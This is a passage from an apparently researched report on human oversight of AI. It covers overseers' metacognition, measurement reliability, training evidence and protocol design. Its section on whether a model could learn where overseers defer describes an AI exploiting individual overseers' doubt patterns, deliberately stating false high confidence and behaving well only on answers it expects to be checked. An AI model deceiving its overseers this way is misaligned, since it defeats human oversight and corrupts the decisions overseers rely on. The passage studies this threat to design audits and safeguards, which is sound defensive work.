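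Students who saw correct explanations were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but among those who saw misleading explanations, confidence no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. An accompanying editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), warns that misinformation weakens the sense of uncertainty that would prompt a student to ask for advice. If an AI can weaken Ben's sense of uncertainty in the same way, he loses the ability that protected him in the calculation.

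The evidence for that loss is thin, though. A student with a 9% success rate got only about two of the 25 questions right, which leaves very few correct answers to compare with the errors. The students also started with little relevant knowledge. Those without explanations were right 21% of the time, and a quarter of their wrong answers fell on the promoted option, which is roughly what guessing among five options would produce. The trial is therefore more informative about overseers who know little about the subject than about someone like Ben on his stronger half. Nobody measured the students' self-knowledge beforehand, so the results can't show whether it would have helped.

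The contrast between correct and misleading explanations is also hard to interpret. Students followed the misleading ones most of the time, yet the correct ones raised accuracy by only two points. The correct explanations should have helped far more if they pointed to the right option as plainly as the misleading ones pointed to the wrong option. The two sets may have differed in how directly they pointed to an answer, as well as in whether they were true. Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation harms such students more than correct guidance helps them, but that conclusion may depend on how the researchers wrote the explanations.

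Other medical studies suggest the basic problem is real. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that students at a similar stage gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but didn't seem to reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which experts and non-experts used AI to diagnose skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations from language models raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong guidance better than non-experts did, and performed best when they saw the AI's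 prediction without any explanation.

### Could a model learn where overseers defer?

Teng and colleagues' trial also suggests that some questions are much better targets than others. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% in the group without explanations. On the least persuasive, it was 42% compared with 23%. A model that recorded which of its answers people accepted could learn differences like these without any theory of metacognition.

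An overseer's self-knowledge might make it easier for a model to learn that particular overseer's weak spots. Ana accepts every answer stated at 90%, so the model can't learn from her decisions where she is weak. Ben accepts those answers only where he is unsure. If he is unsure about database code and sure about user interfaces, the model could learn the pattern from his decisions on a handful of each. If his doubts don't follow any feature the model can detect, it can learn little from his decisions.

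This part of the argument has the least evidence. None of the experiments on strategic models tested whether a model could learn a particular person's pattern of doubt. Even a model that learned such a pattern would gain less than the argument implies, because Ben would often have been wrong on those items anyway.

### Protections against misleading confidence

Feedback on outcomes is the best supported protection against being misled. In Sah and colleagues' study, it largely stopped confidence from swaying people when it was free. In oversight, however, the right answer may arrive late or never, and self-knowledge could then partly replace feedback. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle, 2018) measured 65 people's metacognition in one session and, in another, how much they learned about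 cues that helped predict the right answer. People with better metacognition learned more, although nobody was told whether their answers were right.

Ben could learn about an AI in the same way, by using the answers he is sure of as a rough answer key. Suppose he checks answers the AI gives with 90% confidence, each question has two options, and his errors are independent of the AI's. On 20 items where he is 95% sure, he should disagree with the AI about three times if its confidence is accurate, and about eight times if it is right only 60% of the time. Ana would see about seven disagreements in the first case and nine in the second, which are hard to tell apart. An AI that confined its wrong answers to items where Ben is unsure would pass his check, so a designer with limited outside feedback should use some of it on those items.

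Overseers can also discount extreme confidence, which would protect Ben where deception hurts him most. If he treated every "99%" as no better than 95%, he would keep his own answers on the stronger half of his items. With an honest AI, this would lower his accuracy by four points on those items whenever the AI stated 99%. With a dishonest one, he could gain an average of 0.95 correct verdicts for each deliberately wrong answer he ignored. Discounting would improve his overall accuracy if more than about 4% of the AI's "99%" answers on those items were deliberately wrong.

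An overseer could relax the discount once the AI had proved reliable, but this takes a lot of evidence. Ben would need to see about 60 of the AI's "99%" answers on items like these checked, and all found correct, before he could be reasonably confident that it was right more than 95% of the time. The answers would also have to be chosen at random, since an AI could be scrupulous about the ones it expected someone to check.

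Recording a verdict and a confidence level before seeing the AI's answer protects the overseer's own judgment from its influence, at least at first. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming a view. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reading mammograms changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but their classification in only 9.7%. A record of final verdicts alone would miss these changes. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so rereading may explain some of them.

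Recording their own answer first doesn't stop people from deferring to advice afterwards. The participants who moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates had already entered their own. The record of the first answer is probably most useful to someone other than the overseer. If Ben was 95% sure before he saw the AI's answer and then switched, a protocol could send that item to a second reviewer. This would cover the case where he stands to lose the most, and it would rarely be needed if the AI seldom stated extreme confidence.

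Random audits of confident answers address overseers' tendency to check confident advisers less. If auditors examine 5% of the answers that an AI gives with at least 90% confidence, and 20 of those answers are deliberately wrong, they have a 64% chance of examining at least one of the 20. If they examine 10%, the chance is 88%. Random selection matters because an AI that could predict which answers the auditors would pick could mislead on the others. The auditors must also be able to tell that an answer is wrong, which may take more time, better tools or more expertise than the original overseer had.

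## Can a person's metacognitive skill be measured and trained reliably?

Sending an item to a second reviewer because Ben was 95% sure makes sense only if someone knows how often he is right when he says 95%. A designer would have to learn that from a test, and the test is useful only if Ben would score about the same if he took it again. Psychologists call this consistency reliability. It is unrelated to the reliability term in Murphy's formula.

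Researchers estimate the reliability of metacognitive scores in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation between people's scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered items of one session. It shows how much noise comes from having a limited number of items. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from different days, so it also reflects changes in tiredness, mood or how people use the rating scale. Test-retest reliability matters more for assigning people to work they will do next month.

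### What a weak correlation means for one person

Suppose a designer splits overseers at the median into a better half and a worse half. If scores follow a bell curve and the test-retest reliability is r, the chance that a person lands in the wrong half, compared with their own long-run average, is:

chance of the wrong half = arccos(√r) / π

The chance that a second test would move a person to the other half is arccos(r) / π. The table shows the results of both formulas for the M-ratio, using the test-retest figures Rahnev reports.

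| Trials in the test | Test-retest reliability of M-ratio | In the wrong half | Changes half on a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 37% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 34% | 43% |
| 200 | 0.29 | 32% | 41% |
| 400 | 0.42 | 28% | 36% |

Sorting people into the top and bottom halves of metacognitive skill by coin toss would put 50% of them in the wrong half. Many of the people a test misplaces are close to the median, where the mistake matters little. But even someone one standard deviation better than average has a 20% chance of being placed in the bottom half after 400 trials.

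The same noise matters less when researchers compare groups, because it averages out. If training improved people's true scores by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 200 people in each group would detect the improvement about 90% of the time, even with a reliability of 0.42. Recruiting more people makes the group averages more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of Ben's skill.

Measurement noise also hides real effects when researchers sort people into groups and then compare the groups, as Chiu did with 65 puzzle players. If the M-ratios used to sort them had a reliability of 0.42, about 18 of the players were in the wrong group, which would shrink any real difference between the groups by about a third.

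### How the 17 measures performed

To check validity, Rahnev altered real data to make people's confidence ratings slightly less informative, lowering them by one point on some right answers and raising them by one point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. Average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when only 2% of the trials were altered. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise. The test establishes a fairly modest kind of validity, since it shows that the measures respond to how informative the ratings are, but not that they capture a lasting trait.

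The split-half correlations were high with 100 trials, averaging 0.86 across the 17 measures and 0.85 for the M-ratio. With 50 trials, the average was only 0.42. The test-retest results, from 70 people who judged on six days whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, were much worse, as the table shows.

The high split-half figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, doubling the number of trials should raise a reliability of 0.42 to about 0.60, not 0.86. Using 400 trials instead of 200 also raised the M-ratio's agreement between days from 0.29 to 0.42, which could hardly happen if 200 trials on one day already gave a nearly noise-free score. So a good part of the instability is probably ordinary measurement noise rather than real daily changes in self-knowledge. If so, longer tests should make the scores somewhat more stable.

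Longer tests take a lot of time, though. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for studying individual differences, which is feasible when a trial takes a few seconds. If checking a code change takes five minutes, 400 checks take about 33 hours. Rahnev also recommends items of a single difficulty that people get right more than about 69% of the time, and few oversight tasks would meet both conditions.

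The simpler measures were more stable. With 400 trials, test-retest reliability was 0.73 for the AUC and 0.71 for meta-d', which would put 17% and 18% of people, respectively, in the wrong half. Part of this stability may come from task skill, which affects both measures and was also stable (0.84 for d'). This doesn't matter if a designer only wants to predict how informative someone's confidence will be on similar items.

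All the retest figures come from one dataset and one visual task. Rahnev also excluded people who were right less than 60% of the time, whose scores tend to be especially unstable.

### Evidence from the Confidence Database

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analysed data from 6,912 people in the Confidence Database, a shared collection of psychology experiments that held 145 datasets at the time. None of the measures it tested was independent of task performance, and the M-ratio slightly overcorrected for it, as it did in Rahnev's data. Impossible or implausible values were also common. In studies with fewer than 200 trials, 4% of people had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

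Guggenmos found lower reliability than Rahnev's split-half results suggest, even though both compared alternating trials from the same experiments. With fewer than 400 trials in each half, the correlation between halves for the M-ratio was at most 0.6. It reached about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Below 400 trials, a person's score in one half predicted their score in the other no better than the group average did.

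Rahnev attributes the gap to mixed conditions in many of the pooled experiments. That may be right, but real review work also mixes conditions, so the lower figures seem the better guide for oversight.

In the simulations in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a 250-trial test had a reliability of only 0.2 when accuracy was 60%. In the paper's real data, reliability averaged 0.83 in studies where people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 where they rated confidence separately afterwards. These studies also differed in other ways, but designers lose nothing by using one slider that runs from "certainly clean" to "certainly buggy".

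Newer measures that don't assume bell curves might help. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan to run them through Rahnev's tests. These measures would suit more kinds of task, but they would still rely on the same noisy ratings.

### Habitual confidence is easier to measure

It is much easier to measure how confident someone tends to be than how informative their confidence is. Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, resampled data from 103 studies with 6,000 participants. People's average confidence was more stable than their accuracy, and its reliability levelled off after about 50 trials across a range of task designs. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a similar result from 3,388 people playing an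 online game, with a split-half correlation of 0.90 for 40 trials and 0.97 for 100.

Bouleau and colleagues call their result an upper bound because consistency within a task doesn't show that the trait is stable over time. In Rahnev's data, the trait was fairly stable, with test-retest reliability above 0.86 even for short tests. But in *Consistency within change*, the consistency of confidence ratings in a prediction task was above 0.91 within each session, while agreement between sessions was mostly moderate and as low as 0.48.

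Measuring calibration also takes more items than measuring average confidence, because calibration depends on accuracy too. If a reviewer is right about 70% of the time, 50 items give a margin of error of 13 percentage points on her accuracy, and at least roughly the same on her net confidence. With 200 items, the margin falls to 6 points, which is small enough to detect Cleo's overconfidence of 24.5 points but too large to rank people who differ by only a few points.

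### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

A designer could shorten the test by using quick items, such as judgments about dots or trivia questions, instead of real oversight work. This helps only if people who judge their own accuracy well on the quick items also do so in oversight work.

A person's habitual level of confidence largely carries over from one kind of task to another. Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, find that studies consistently show a stable tendency towards high or low confidence across perception, memory for events and general knowledge. This tendency carries over more dependably than miscalibration, because miscalibration also depends on how accurate the person is at each task. Someone who says "85%" on everything is well calibrated on a task she gets 85% right and badly overconfident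 on one she gets 60% right.

The evidence conflicts on whether resolution is a general ability. The strongest evidence for a general ability comes from *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, which compared people's M-ratios on two memory tasks, a visual task and a test of executive function (planning and mental control). M-ratios correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, including some pairs where skill at one task didn't predict skill at the other.

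Other evidence suggests that a person's metacognitive skill can differ between perception and memory. *Intention offloading* found that M-ratios on two visual tasks were correlated with each other but not with the equivalent measure for memory. Mazancieux and colleagues describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who judged their own perceptions poorly but their memories normally. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 24 people's M-ratios for perception and memory differed by more than zero, but this is weak evidence because noise alone would make any two scores differ.

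Measurement problems could push the correlations in either direction. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.42, their scores can't correlate at much more than 0.42 on average, even if they measure the same ability, so some of the null results may be misleading. But Mazancieux and her co-authors point out that the statistical method behind most of the positive results can inflate correlations. A shared tendency towards high confidence could also make the M-ratios look related, since higher ratings tend to raise them. The reviewers conclude that there is no evidence for a strong general ability, in which the same process monitors every kind of task. A weaker overlap seems likely.

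A weak overlap in self-knowledge across tasks isn't much use for assigning people. If people's true self-knowledge about dots correlated at 0.5 with their true self-knowledge about code, a fairly generous assumption, a 400-trial dot test with a reliability of 0.42 would put about 39% of people in the wrong half of a ranking for code review. The overlap may be weaker still for tasks like looking for bugs. Mazancieux and colleagues note that the correlations appear when people choose between two alternatives but seem to disappear when they judge whether something is present.

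### What feedback and training change

The largest experiments on feedback suggest that training people with feedback reduces bias but doesn't change resolution, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom were told after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback didn't change their skill at the task either. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain why neither skill nor resolution changed, since participants in the second experiment completed 3,350 trials over seven days.

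In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave 29 people feedback and payment over eight sessions according to how well their confidence matched their accuracy on a visual task. Over the same number of sessions, a control group of 32 got feedback and payment for accuracy alone. The first group's M-ratios improved, and the improvement extended to a memory task they hadn't trained on.

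Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the timing of the improvement did not fit a training effect. The improvement appeared abruptly between the first session, which served as a baseline, and the second. From then on, through eight training sessions, the trained group improved no more than the control group.

Payment for good confidence ratings also began at the second session, and the four-point scale changed meaning for the trained group. The lowest rating had first meant a guess, with a 50% chance of being right, but the new instructions defined it as being certain of having made a mistake. People are rarely certain of that in such a task, so the trained group had reason to give higher ratings, which can raise the M-ratio by itself.

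Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with the payments and the scale held constant. The improvement disappeared, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, which is only moderate evidence. Only 18 of the 69 people who finished the first session were left in the analysis, and the researchers compared them with the original study's control group instead of a new one. Still, the original result is no longer much reason for a designer to expect such training to work.

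The average across studies looks better. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 46 articles covering 5,618 people. Training improved measures of bias by 0.49 standard deviations, resolution by 0.33 and efficiency (usually the M-ratio) by 0.62. But the analysis covers many kinds of training, accepts trials without random assignment, and inherits any flaws in those studies like the ones Rouy and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues also cite several failures, including a nine-month mindfulness programme that had no effect on self-knowledge about perception. Another preprint, *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making*, reports a gain after three sessions with 34 people per group, but this result needs to be replicated, as Carpenter's was.

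Training in probability forecasting has worked better, and the results fit the pattern that bias changes more easily than resolution. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgments per session and then got detailed feedback on their calibration. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over to only some other tasks. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events, about an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%. Brier scores can improve through better calibration, better resolution or simply knowing more, so this result doesn't show that the forecasters got better at judging their own knowledge.

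In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, the closest experiment to a decision about relying on an AI, 164 people could use an external aid instead of their own memory. They underestimated themselves by 14.5 points on average before the task and by 6.3 afterwards. The group without feedback improved significantly, though less than the group that got it, so practice alone may remove part of a bias.

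### What to select for and what to correct

Habitual confidence is the easiest part of a person's metacognition to measure, but it's a poor reason to turn anyone away because it's also the easiest to correct. A designer could discover Cleo's overconfidence in an afternoon by scoring 25 of the answers Cleo gave with 90% confidence. About 11 would be right, and someone who was truly right 90% of the time would score that low less than once in a million tries.

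Whether to correct Cleo's stated confidence with software or training depends on who uses it. If a program uses it to route items, the program can adjust her numbers first, and she doesn't need to change. If Cleo decides when to accept the AI's answer, correcting the numbers only in software won't help her, so training her with feedback is better. If the designer uses both, they have to refit the software's correction after the training.

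Resolution is the part of metacognitive skill worth selecting for, since neither software nor any well-replicated training seems able to supply it. The best available test is probably a person's AUC on the same kind of work, calculated over time from items that auditors check anyway. Even a noisy test can raise the average resolution of a large team. Choosing the top half of a pool with a test whose reliability is 0.73 gives about 85% of the improvement that a perfect test would, and a reliability of 0.42 still gives about 65%. But a noisy test also puts some people in the wrong half, so a designer should be more cautious about using such scores for decisions about a single overseer, such as whether Ben may overrule the AI.

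Changing the procedure might also improve resolution without changing the person. In the *Think twice* experiments, people rated their confidence a second time after each visual judgment. The second rating was more informative than the first, and so was the average of the two. One explanation is that each rating contains some separate noise, which averaging reduces. Asking for a second rating doesn't require knowing whether an overseer resembles Ana or Ben, but we don't yet know whether it helps with judgments that take minutes instead of seconds.

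## Should oversight protocols be matched to the overseer?

Matching means giving overseers different protocols according to their metacognitive profiles. For example, a designer might let Ben decide when to overrule the AI but have a program make that choice for Ana. Matching helps only if the best protocol differs from person to person. If one protocol is best for everyone, the designer should use that one, even if some people gain much more from it than others.

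### Different gains and different best protocols

The table repeats Ana, Ben and Cleo's accuracy with and without the confidence signal from the AI that is right on 95% of the items where it is confident and 55% of the rest.

| Overseer | Knows only the AI's average accuracy | Also sees its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 82.5% |
| Ben | 85% | 85% |
| Cleo | 70% | 82.5% |

Some overseers gain more from the confidence signal than others, but none does better without it. A designer who measured all three would learn who benefits most but would still show the signal to everyone.

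Suppose Ana says she is 97% sure every time, and the designer has to choose between two protocols. In one, the overseer sees the AI's answer and confidence and then decides. In the other, a program accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and sends the remaining questions to the overseer, who answers them alone.

| Overseer | Overseer decides | Program routes |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 85% | 82.5% |
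| Overconfident Ana | 70% | 82.5% |

Ben does worse under routing because he has to answer some items that he gets right 45% of the time and the AI gets right 55% of the time. Ana does better because routing stops her from ignoring the AI. The best protocol for Ben is the worst for Ana, which is called a crossover. The idea comes from research on aptitude-treatment interactions in educational psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow asked whether different pupils learn best from different kinds of teaching.

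The most that matching can add is:

value of matching = average accuracy with each person's best protocol − best average accuracy with a single protocol

With equal numbers of Bens and overconfident Anas, matching gives 83.75%, 1.25 points more than routing everyone. Without a crossover, matching gains nothing. Routing Ben by mistake loses 2.5 points, and mistakenly letting this Ana decide loses 12.5. If the designer misclassifies both types equally often, matching does worse than routing everyone once more than one person in six has the wrong protocol. A short test would distinguish these two people, but most people differ less, and measures of resolution are noisy.

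Much of the evidence on who benefits from AI concerns how much different people gain from it. Caplin and colleagues found that well-calibrated people gained more from the same AI display, but this doesn't show that poorly calibrated people would have done better with another one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%. When it gave only its reasoning, the groups didn't differ significantly. The form of help changed the gap between the groups (an interaction), but the same form could still be best for both.

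### Showing the AI's conclusions or only its evidence

Overseers who can tell when the AI is wrong should benefit from seeing its verdict and confidence, while those who can't may do better seeing only the evidence it has gathered. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on separate groups of raters, plus a group with no assistance. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The "about 45%" is calculated from the other published figures.

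| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict helped most when the AI was right and did serious harm when the AI was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce their over-reliance on the verdict.

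These are averages over all raters, so they can't show whether some people would have done better with the verdict. The raters reported their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers didn't use those reports. Someone could reanalyse them to look for a crossover, although each rater judged only about 36 sentences.

The change in the raters between rounds offers a rough substitute. By the last round, when the raters had had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Evidence alone was still the best option or statistically tied for best in both rounds, so a designer who kept using it as raters improved would have lost little accuracy. The main drawback would have been that raters took longer when they had evidence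 to read.

Practice also makes the best result harder to interpret. When majority votes from evidence-assisted raters replaced the AI's verdict on its low-confidence sentences, accuracy across the whole dataset reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted votes. But the assisted votes were collected later and included raters from earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues ran both versions at the same time in the last round, accuracy was 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without it.

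### Taking the overseer's verdict first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's should suit those who judge well alone but defer to the AI too easily. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found some support for this. In their second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI's recommendation appeared before they answered, after they answered, not at all, or in a mixture of these ways.

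People's over-reliance on the AI in the first half of the session predicted their over-reliance in the second, so a designer could measure this tendency fairly quickly. Among people who saw the mixture, only those who over-relied little were more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone. For those who over-relied a lot, showing the recommendation afterwards seemed to raise accuracy by slowing them down.

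This is close to the evidence needed to justify matching, but the analysis was exploratory. It also sorted people by how they used the AI, which depends not only on their self-knowledge but also on their trust in the AI and their skill at the puzzles.

Having people answer a question before they see an AI's answer doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently afterwards. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

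Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, and neither group did better than accepting every answer would have. After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This is what confirmation bias would produce, since an unbiased researcher's confidence in a wrong answer should fall on average. However, only 12 of the answers were wrong, so a few unusually misleading questions could have had a large effect. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less when the answer was wrong.

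The aid was also weak. Experts who reviewed the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The main analyses compare people with and without those questions and don't show whether people with better self-knowledge resisted the bias.

### Routing items by confidence

Routing items by the AI's confidence should suit overconfident overseers like Ana, who would otherwise overrule the AI too often. Ben's confidence shows which items to give him, so routing by the overseer's confidence should suit him.

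Rishub Jain also led a 2026 follow-up to the fact-checking study. In that paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 items, including exam questions, questions about long texts, factual searches and tests of spotting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered the items. The researchers left out one dataset that the model had almost entirely solved, used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules, and tested them on the other 952.

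GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority vote of up to three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 points (about four items) more than GPT-5-mini alone. By the researchers' estimate, the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have added nearly nine points to the AI's accuracy. But the AI's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong, so the rules couldn't separate those items from the rest. On the deception datasets, its confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

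Adding people's confidence hardly helped. One rule used the human answer only when the AI was unsure and the people were sure. It scored 69.3%, compared with 69.2% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone, a difference of about one item. This is probably because people's confidence carried little information. Its Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50%" every time. A single correction applied to everyone improved the score to 0.222. These scores describe the average confidence of people who agreed with the majority, so a few individuals with Ben's self-knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

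The results were more encouraging on the 122 test items from the set where the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and the human majority on 35.2%. A rule that gave an item to people only when the AI's confidence was low and no higher than theirs reached 41.8%, while perfect routing would have reached 53.3%. The rule captured about a quarter of the possible gain, but it got only five more items right than the AI alone.

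The fact-checking researchers used one threshold for their whole pool, and Xu and colleagues set thresholds by type of task, so neither study fitted a routing rule to each person. The errors that people and the AI made suggest that it may be better to match protocols to the type of task than to the person. In one deception dataset, people tended to notice attempts at social manipulation, while the AI tended to notice technical threats. A designer could use such a difference without testing anyone's metacognition.

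### Debate

Debate should suit judges who can recognise a good argument on a subject they couldn't have researched themselves. A judge's resolution matters too, because a judge who knows when she is unsure can ask for another round or pass the case on.

Human results for simple debates are weak so far. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts were right on 64.9% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, a difference that was not significant. The debate format avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had so much text to read that many may have ignored it.

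In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering. Those who also saw its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%. Each person answered only four questions, far too few to estimate their metacognitive profile.

An untested proposal from 2025 is to measure debate judges by meta-d'. Before choosing a winner, judges would say whether each smaller claim in the debate was true and how sure they were. Researchers would use these answers to calculate each judge's d' and meta-d' for telling truthful claims from manipulative ones. One debater would be an AI trained on data from psychology experiments so that it could exploit human biases. Another AI would flag claims likely to exploit these biases, and the system would block them or show them with a warning.

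The proposal would yield many ratings per debate instead of one, but claims within a debate depend on one another and vary in difficulty, which can distort the M-ratio. If each debate contained ten usable claims, reaching the 400 trials that Rahnev recommends would take 40 debates, each with an answer key. The proposal also uses a high M-ratio as a sign of good calibration, but a judge as overconfident as Cleo could have one.

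### Weighting ratings by confidence or record

The UK AI Security Institute asks whether weighting human ratings by the raters' confidence could help developers align models better. Developers could give less weight to the ratings a person was unsure of, or to all ratings from a poorly calibrated person. The institute also asks whether it would help to pool several people's confidence-weighted ratings, and whether raters should discuss an item first.

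Weighting individual ratings should suit people with good resolution. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether code has a bug, and each is right on 90% of one half of the items and 50% of the other half. They know which half is which, the halves are unrelated between reviewers, and their errors are independent. A simple majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by its log-odds:

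weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that the vote is right. A vote with a 90% chance of being right has a weight of 2.20, and one with a 50% chance has a weight of zero. Weighted voting is right 85.9% of the time. If all three reviewers were right 70% of the time on everything, as Ana is, their votes would have equal weights and the accuracy would stay at 78.4%.

But taking stated confidence at face value is risky. If one of the three said "99%" every time, her vote would have a weight of 4.60, more than the other two combined (4.39). She would decide every case, and accuracy would fall to 70%. Weighting her votes by her actual success rate of 70% would restore accuracy to 85.9%.

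Correcting Cleo's numbers makes more sense than discounting her votes. Giving less weight to poorly calibrated people is a cruder solution, because it would favour Ana over Cleo.

There seems to be no published test of whether weighting ratings this way improves model training. The strongest related result comes from Yáñez and colleagues, who found that adding a human to a team of models reliably helped only when the combination used each member's confidence.

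### Two attempts to personalise AI support

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is the most direct attempt to match AI support to people's self-knowledge. In the study, 159 people read eight facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice items with feedback, one group continued without AI. Another group always answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer.

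A third group received personalised support. The researchers compared each person's average confidence on the practice items with their accuracy, and classed people as well calibrated if the two differed by five points or less. If an overconfident person was also more confident than the AI, they saw the AI's answer immediately when it was confident and answered first when it wasn't. For well-calibrated people, the system usually adopted the person's answer or the AI's, whichever had the higher confidence. People who outperformed the AI received no help from it.

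| Support | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.4% | 0.19 |
| Same AI support for everyone | 70.3% | 0.09 |
| Personalised AI support | 67.1% | 0.13 |

Both kinds of support improved accuracy, but personalised support was no better than uniform support. Uniform support scored 3.2 points higher, but the difference wasn't significant. The range of uncertainty runs from a 1.2-point advantage for personalised support to a 7.6-point disadvantage, so these particular personalisation rules are unlikely to have a large benefit over uniform support.

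The experiment provides less evidence about matching in general, because 46 of the 53 people in the personalised group fell into the same category. It therefore mostly compared two uniform protocols. The categories were also unreliable, because measuring a person's accuracy on twenty items gives a margin of error of about 21 points, far too wide to tell whether their confidence is within five points of their accuracy. Cau and Spano also attribute the improvement with AI to people agreeing with it more, rather than using its advice more critically.

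A better test for a crossover would measure people's profiles first and then assign protocols at random, so that people with similar profiles used different protocols. The researchers could then check whether the best protocol changed with the profile. Cau and Spano instead chose the protocols by rules drawn from earlier research, which may have been wrong.

A designer could skip the profile and learn directly which protocol suits each person. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a program called Modiste to do this, described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*. It estimates how often a person errs with each form of support on each kind of question, and usually chooses the form with the lowest estimated error. For example, it might hide a language model's answers from someone who is good at mathematics but show them to the same person on biology questions. In simulations,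 personalised support beat a single policy for everyone when people's expertise followed certain patterns. Where personalisation had no benefit, the program did as well as the best single form of support. The researchers also tested it with 80 people.

Modiste matches support to people's knowledge rather than their metacognitive skill, and it needs the right answer after every question. It would also be slow to learn small differences. A designer would need about 1,700 scored items under each protocol to establish that Ben is 2.5 points more accurate when he decides for himself.

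### Simpler alternatives

The main alternatives to matching protocols to overseers are correcting everyone's stated confidence, pooling several overseers, choosing better overseers, and finding one protocol that works tolerably for all of them. None of these requires showing a crossover, where one protocol works better for some overseers and another works better for others.

Correcting stated confidence comes closest to matching the protocol to the overseer, because the software can learn a separate correction for each person while everyone follows the same procedure. Xu and colleagues' single correction improved the Brier score by 0.03. Personal corrections might do better for people like Cleo, but not for people like Ana.

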